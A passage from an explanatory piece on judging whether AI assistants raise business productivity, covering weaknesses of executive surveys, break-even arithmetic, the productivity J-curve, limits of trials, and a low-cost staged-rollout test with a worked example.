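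Respondents gave their own judgment, which may not match their company's accounts, and someone who sees no effect may not know how to look for one, so the 63% is not a reliable measure of how often AI fails. The 37% is not a reliable measure of success either, since "any contribution" could be a tenth of one per cent of profit. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also called its impact significant.

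Most of the people who answered were senior. Of the 1,490 who described AI's effect on their own work, 654 were top executives and another 424 were other executives or senior managers. They know more about profits than junior staff do, but they may also have approved the spending on AI. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the answers came from 97 countries and that McKinsey weighted them by each country's share of the world economy. Weighting stops one country from counting too heavily, but it doesn't make executives' guesses more accurate. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said it had.

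McKinsey also compared the successful 6% with everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of the successful group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, against a quarter of the others, and McKinsey presents this as a lesson for the rest. The lesson may be a good one, but the comparison is again between groups that chose different paths. Well-run companies may both redesign their work and make more money for other reasons. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this lesson, because it sells advice on how to reorganise companies.

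An AI product can save workers time without raising their firm's profit. Suppose a firm has 1,000 office workers and a wage bill of $60 million, and an assistant saves each worker 3% of their time. That time is worth $1.8 million a year. At $30 per worker per month, the licences cost $360,000 a year. To break even, the firm must turn a fifth of the saved time into lower costs or extra earnings. It loses money if the time goes into unnecessary meetings. Even if the firm used all the saved time productively, its profit would rise by $1.44 million a year. If profit normally varies by $2 million a year because of prices, interest rates and lost customers, nobody could identify that gain in the accounts.

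### What trials can miss

Results often appear some time after people start using a product. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time on training and reorganisation and see the benefits only afterwards. Suppose a tool saves 3% of staff time in the first year, but learning to use it takes 5%. In the second year it saves 8% and learning takes 1%. A one-year trial would find a loss of 2%, although after two years the firm is ahead by 5% of a year's staff time. Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish workplaces may be at the bottom of such a curve. This argument can excuse any disappointing result, but it becomes testable if the seller or the manager says in advance how large the benefit will be and when it should appear.

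Trial results also become outdated. Most of the workers in the Copilot trial used the product as it was in 2023 and 2024, the Danish records end in December 2024, and the Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. METR's results for programmers changed direction within a year as tools improved. An old trial that found no benefit is therefore weak evidence against a current product. Findings about engagement may last longer, because a better model cannot help students who never use it.

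Giving an assistant to a few people can hide benefits that need a whole team. In the Copilot trial, the median worker had one close colleague with a licence. A team in which everyone has an assistant might replace a weekly meeting with a written summary, but one person can't do that alone. Researchers can test for such effects by randomly choosing whole teams to get the assistant, but this requires many more people.

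Output is also hard to measure in many jobs. A call centre can count the problems its staff solve, but a lawyer who writes fewer pages may have written a better contract. A trial can measure only what its designers thought to record, and it would have missed that Copilot's notes made meetings easier to follow for one employee in the UK trials. Where output is hard to count, independent experts can grade samples of work without knowing who had the assistant.

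### A cheap test for a buyer

Few employers can afford a research project, but many introduce software in stages anyway. If they choose the order by lottery, the people still waiting become a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

Suppose a company has 600 customer-service staff and gives an assistant to 200 of them in January, 200 in April and 200 in July. It records how many cases each person resolves per week:

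| Group | Before | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access from January | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| Access from April | 50 | 51 | 54 |
| Access from July | 50 | 51 | 52 |

By June the first group is resolving five more cases a week than before. People still waiting for the assistant improved by two, perhaps because of a simpler returns policy, so the assistant accounts for about three of the five. Without this comparison group, a manager would credit all five to the assistant. The gain from the assistant was two cases a week in the first group's first three months and three in the next three, which suggests that people get more from it as they learn to use it.

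Each group's average has to include everyone in the group, even people who never open the assistant. The company can record use separately and divide the difference in average results by the difference in use, as in the earlier example, to estimate how much the assistant helps people who take it up.

The test needs enough people to distinguish an effect from chance. If individual output typically varies by 20%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.4% between 200 people with access and 400 without. The first quarter's gain of two cases, or 3.9%, is slightly larger than that. With a tenth as many staff, chance could produce a gap of 11%, so the company would learn little from one quarter. It could reduce the uncertainty by comparing how much each person's output changed from their own earlier output.

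The company should choose its main measure of success before it sees any results. If it checks 20 measures of an assistant that has no effect, it can expect about one to look significant by chance, and it might then report that one as a success. The measure should also be something the company wants for its own sake. At MedTech Corp, that would have been sales instead of queries.

Finally, the company needs to count the time spent checking and correcting the assistant's work, including time spent by people who don't use it. Suppose a reply to a customer takes 20 minutes to write by hand and eight with AI, an apparent saving of 12 minutes. If the writer then spends five minutes checking it and a supervisor spends three correcting it, the company saves only four minutes. If the customer writes back because the answer was wrong, and the second reply takes ten minutes, the company loses six minutes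 overall.
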